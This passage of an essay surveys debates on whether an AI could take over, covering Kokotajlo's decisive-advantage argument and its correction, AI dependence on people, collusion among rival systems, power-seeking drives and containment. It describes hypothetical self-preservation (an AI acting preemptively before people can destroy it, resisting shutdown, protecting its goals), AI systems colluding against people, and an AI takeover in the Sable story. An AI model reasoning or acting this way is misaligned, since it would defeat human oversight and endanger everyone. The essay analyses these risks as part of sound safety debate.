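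A story can show that this order of events is coherent, but not that it is likely. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that Sable succeeds partly because nobody does much to stop it. Its developers do no real safety testing, there is no meaningful regulation, and nobody suspects that an AI is behind the disaster. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Sable can. Since Kraus wrote, OpenAI's agents have broken into another company during a test, so it is no longer far-fetched that an AI could be responsible for an attack.

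Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow their story. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, who can't predict the program's moves but can predict losing. The comparison is less convincing if the AI starts with fewer resources than humanity. Even Stockfish can lose if it starts with too few pieces, and a new AI would start without factories, territory or legal rights.

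### Whether a modest lead could be enough

Sudden progress might give one AI project a large lead. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a modest lead could be enough for a decisive advantage, even if progress were gradual and many projects contributed. He accepted Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

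Kokotajlo believed that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

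Critics said a project would need to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that it could use everyone else's published ideas while keeping its own secret. Suppose ten projects each have ten new ideas a year, and nine of them publish everything. The tenth can use 100 new ideas a year and the others can use 90, so it gets further ahead even though it does just a tenth of the research.

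He later found a mistake in this argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. In the example, a project that is 90 ideas ahead has a one-year lead because its rivals need a year to gain that many. If research becomes ten times faster, they gain 900 ideas a year, and a 90-idea lead is only about five weeks.

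A three-year lead, which he thought would be enough at that speed, now amounts to 2,700 ideas. The secretive project adds only 100 ideas a year to its lead, so it would need about 26 more years to reach that number. This estimate leaves out any speedup from having more ideas to work with, but the speedup would have to be very large to close the gap.

Kokotajlo compares the projects to cars speeding up as they join a motorway. Two identical cars that start three seconds apart stay three seconds apart, even as the distance between them grows. Published research is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds shrinks.

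He concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if a project could keep it. He thinks one company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the same example, a 30% share would let a company with no lead build a three-year lead sooner, but this would still take about seven years, so the company would probably need a head start too. Today's leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which is near the bottom of his range.

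A new method that produced superintelligence in one step would avoid this problem, because the lead would appear all at once instead of building up over years.

### Dependence on people

An AI runs on chips that need electricity, cooling and repairs, and people still do most of the work of providing these. Sotala points out that an AI would gain nothing by destroying a civilisation whose power stations it relied on. It would first need to be able to run or replace them.

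This protection may weaken over time. Another reader of Sotala's essay noted that automation makes it easier for an AI to survive without people. If robots could build factories and more robots, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, an AI might eventually need no human workers. Sable keeps some people alive to run the infrastructure until machines can replace them.

An AI's dependence on people is also less of an obstacle to controlling them than to destroying them. Dictators depend on the people who run power stations but still control them. Sotala warns that this dependence may not protect people, because an AI that expected them to destroy it might think waiting was worse than acting before it could survive alone.

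### Rival AI systems

A new AI might face billions of capable AI agents working for other people. Kraus thinks these agents could help stop any one system from taking over. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), similarly argues that the new AI should be compared with people who have the best available AI tools. If each advance also gives people better tools, the gap between them and the new AI may stay small.

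Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between companies or countries wouldn't help if their AI systems cooperated against people. But *Some thoughts on AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* notes that his argument starts by assuming such cooperation. In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky guesses that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AI systems at different companies having to coordinate.

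Yudkowsky and Soares expect the rival systems to offer no protection, because people wouldn't know how to keep any of them on humanity's side. Kraus answers that the systems might not need to be perfectly aligned to avoid widespread collusion.

Much depends on whether the systems would fail together. Suppose ten companies each have an AI with a 10% chance of turning against people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten turn is one in ten billion. If the companies use such similar data and training methods that the systems always fail together, the chance is still 10%. Nobody knows where between these two extremes real systems would fall.

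### A smaller margin of superiority

A single AI only somewhat smarter than a person might achieve much less than its intelligence suggests. Grace argues that human power comes mostly from large numbers of people sharing and accumulating discoveries. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

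This counts strongly against one slightly superhuman system inventing decisive technology alone, but much less against Karnofsky's millions of copies, which could divide up work and share what they learned as a society does. Grace accepts that AI would probably be better than people at taking in information and coordinating, but adds that the profits from its work would go to its owners, so a large AI workforce wouldn't automatically have resources of its own.

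Some problems also leave little room for a smarter system to do better. Weather is so chaotic that AI probably can't predict it much further ahead than people can, and Grace suggests that complicated strategies might fail for the same reason. To win a contest, however, an AI only needs to be better than its opponents.

### Whether it would want power

A takeover happens only if something able to take over tries to. Karnofsky sets aside the question of whether AI systems would try to overthrow humanity by assuming that they do, and Kokotajlo allows that a project with a decisive advantage might choose not to use it.

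The usual reason to expect power-seeking is that power helps with almost any goal. An AI can't finish its task if someone turns it off, and it can often do more with more money or computing power. Yudkowsky and Soares use "wanting" to describe behaviour, as in saying that a chess program defends its queen because it "wants" to win. They expect that training an AI to be effective will produce such drives. *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a supplement to the book, traces Sable's behaviour to habits it learned in training, such as seeking knowledge and never wasting a scarce resource.

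Grace doubts that useful AI must pursue goals so relentlessly. A system could help make a supermarket profitable by planning and forecasting, without doing everything possible to raise its profits. If an AI's goals reach only a few days ahead, it has little reason to spend years gaining power. Customers may also prefer predictable systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules. Kraus adds that engineers can pause training, test a model and change it, which nobody could do during human evolution.

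These are good reasons to reject the idea that every capable AI would seek power. But some still might, and companies are building agents that pursue longer tasks with less supervision.

An AI's motives also affect whether takeover or self-improvement comes first. Salib's reluctant AI declines to build a successor because it has lasting goals to protect, and those goals would also make power useful to it. An AI without such goals would have no reason to refuse if its developers asked it for a better model. The systems most likely to take over for their own ends may therefore be the most likely to put off improving themselves, while more compliant systems could help companies produce an intelligence explosion.

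### What changes without an explosion

Mennen argues that an AI that hasn't been through an intelligence explosion would probably exceed people by a smaller margin, so an attempt to take over would be more likely to fail. Progress would also be slower, which would give people more warning and allow several AI systems to reach similar levels of capability.

He has gradual progress in mind. A superintelligence that appeared in one step would also arrive without an intelligence explosion, but if Byrnes is right about how suddenly this could happen, most of these advantages would be missing. The table compares the three cases.

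| | After an explosion | Gradual progress | One-step superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over people | very large | smaller | possibly very large |
| Warning | short | probably years | possibly very little |
| Contenders | probably few | probably many | probably one at first |
| Chance of containing it | very low | better | probably low |

Containment here means limiting what a system can do or reach, whatever its goals. Mennen thinks it would be "pretty much hopeless" after an intelligence explosion but more useful against an AI with a smaller advantage. Such an AI might also be easier to align, because people could notice and correct problems, and it would be less able to exploit small differences between the goals they gave it and the goals they intended.

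More warning helps only if people act on it. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, which usually shows some signs beforehand but can turn into open conflict very quickly. A commenter on *The Problem* is more hopeful, because several years with roughly human-level AI would change the world before a stronger AI arrived.

Collier argues that gradual progress would give people more than one attempt to get alignment right. Harms replies that people can learn from failures in weaker systems but would have no experience with a system able to take over until one existed. Kraus questions this sharp division, arguing that if abilities rise smoothly, methods that worked on one generation may need only small changes for the next.

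Having more AI systems competing for power isn't necessarily safer. Mennen points out that several systems could each gain a decisive advantage over people without having one over each other, so people would lose control even though no single system had won. Harms sees no reason why several systems couldn't improve rapidly at the same time, so an intelligence explosion could also produce many competitors.

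Mennen suggested that early safety work should focus on the risks from an explosion, because people would have more time to deal with slower dangers as they appeared. That advice makes sense if the only alternative to an explosion is gradual progress. But a superintelligence created in one step might leave just as little time, so preparations for it would also have to start early.
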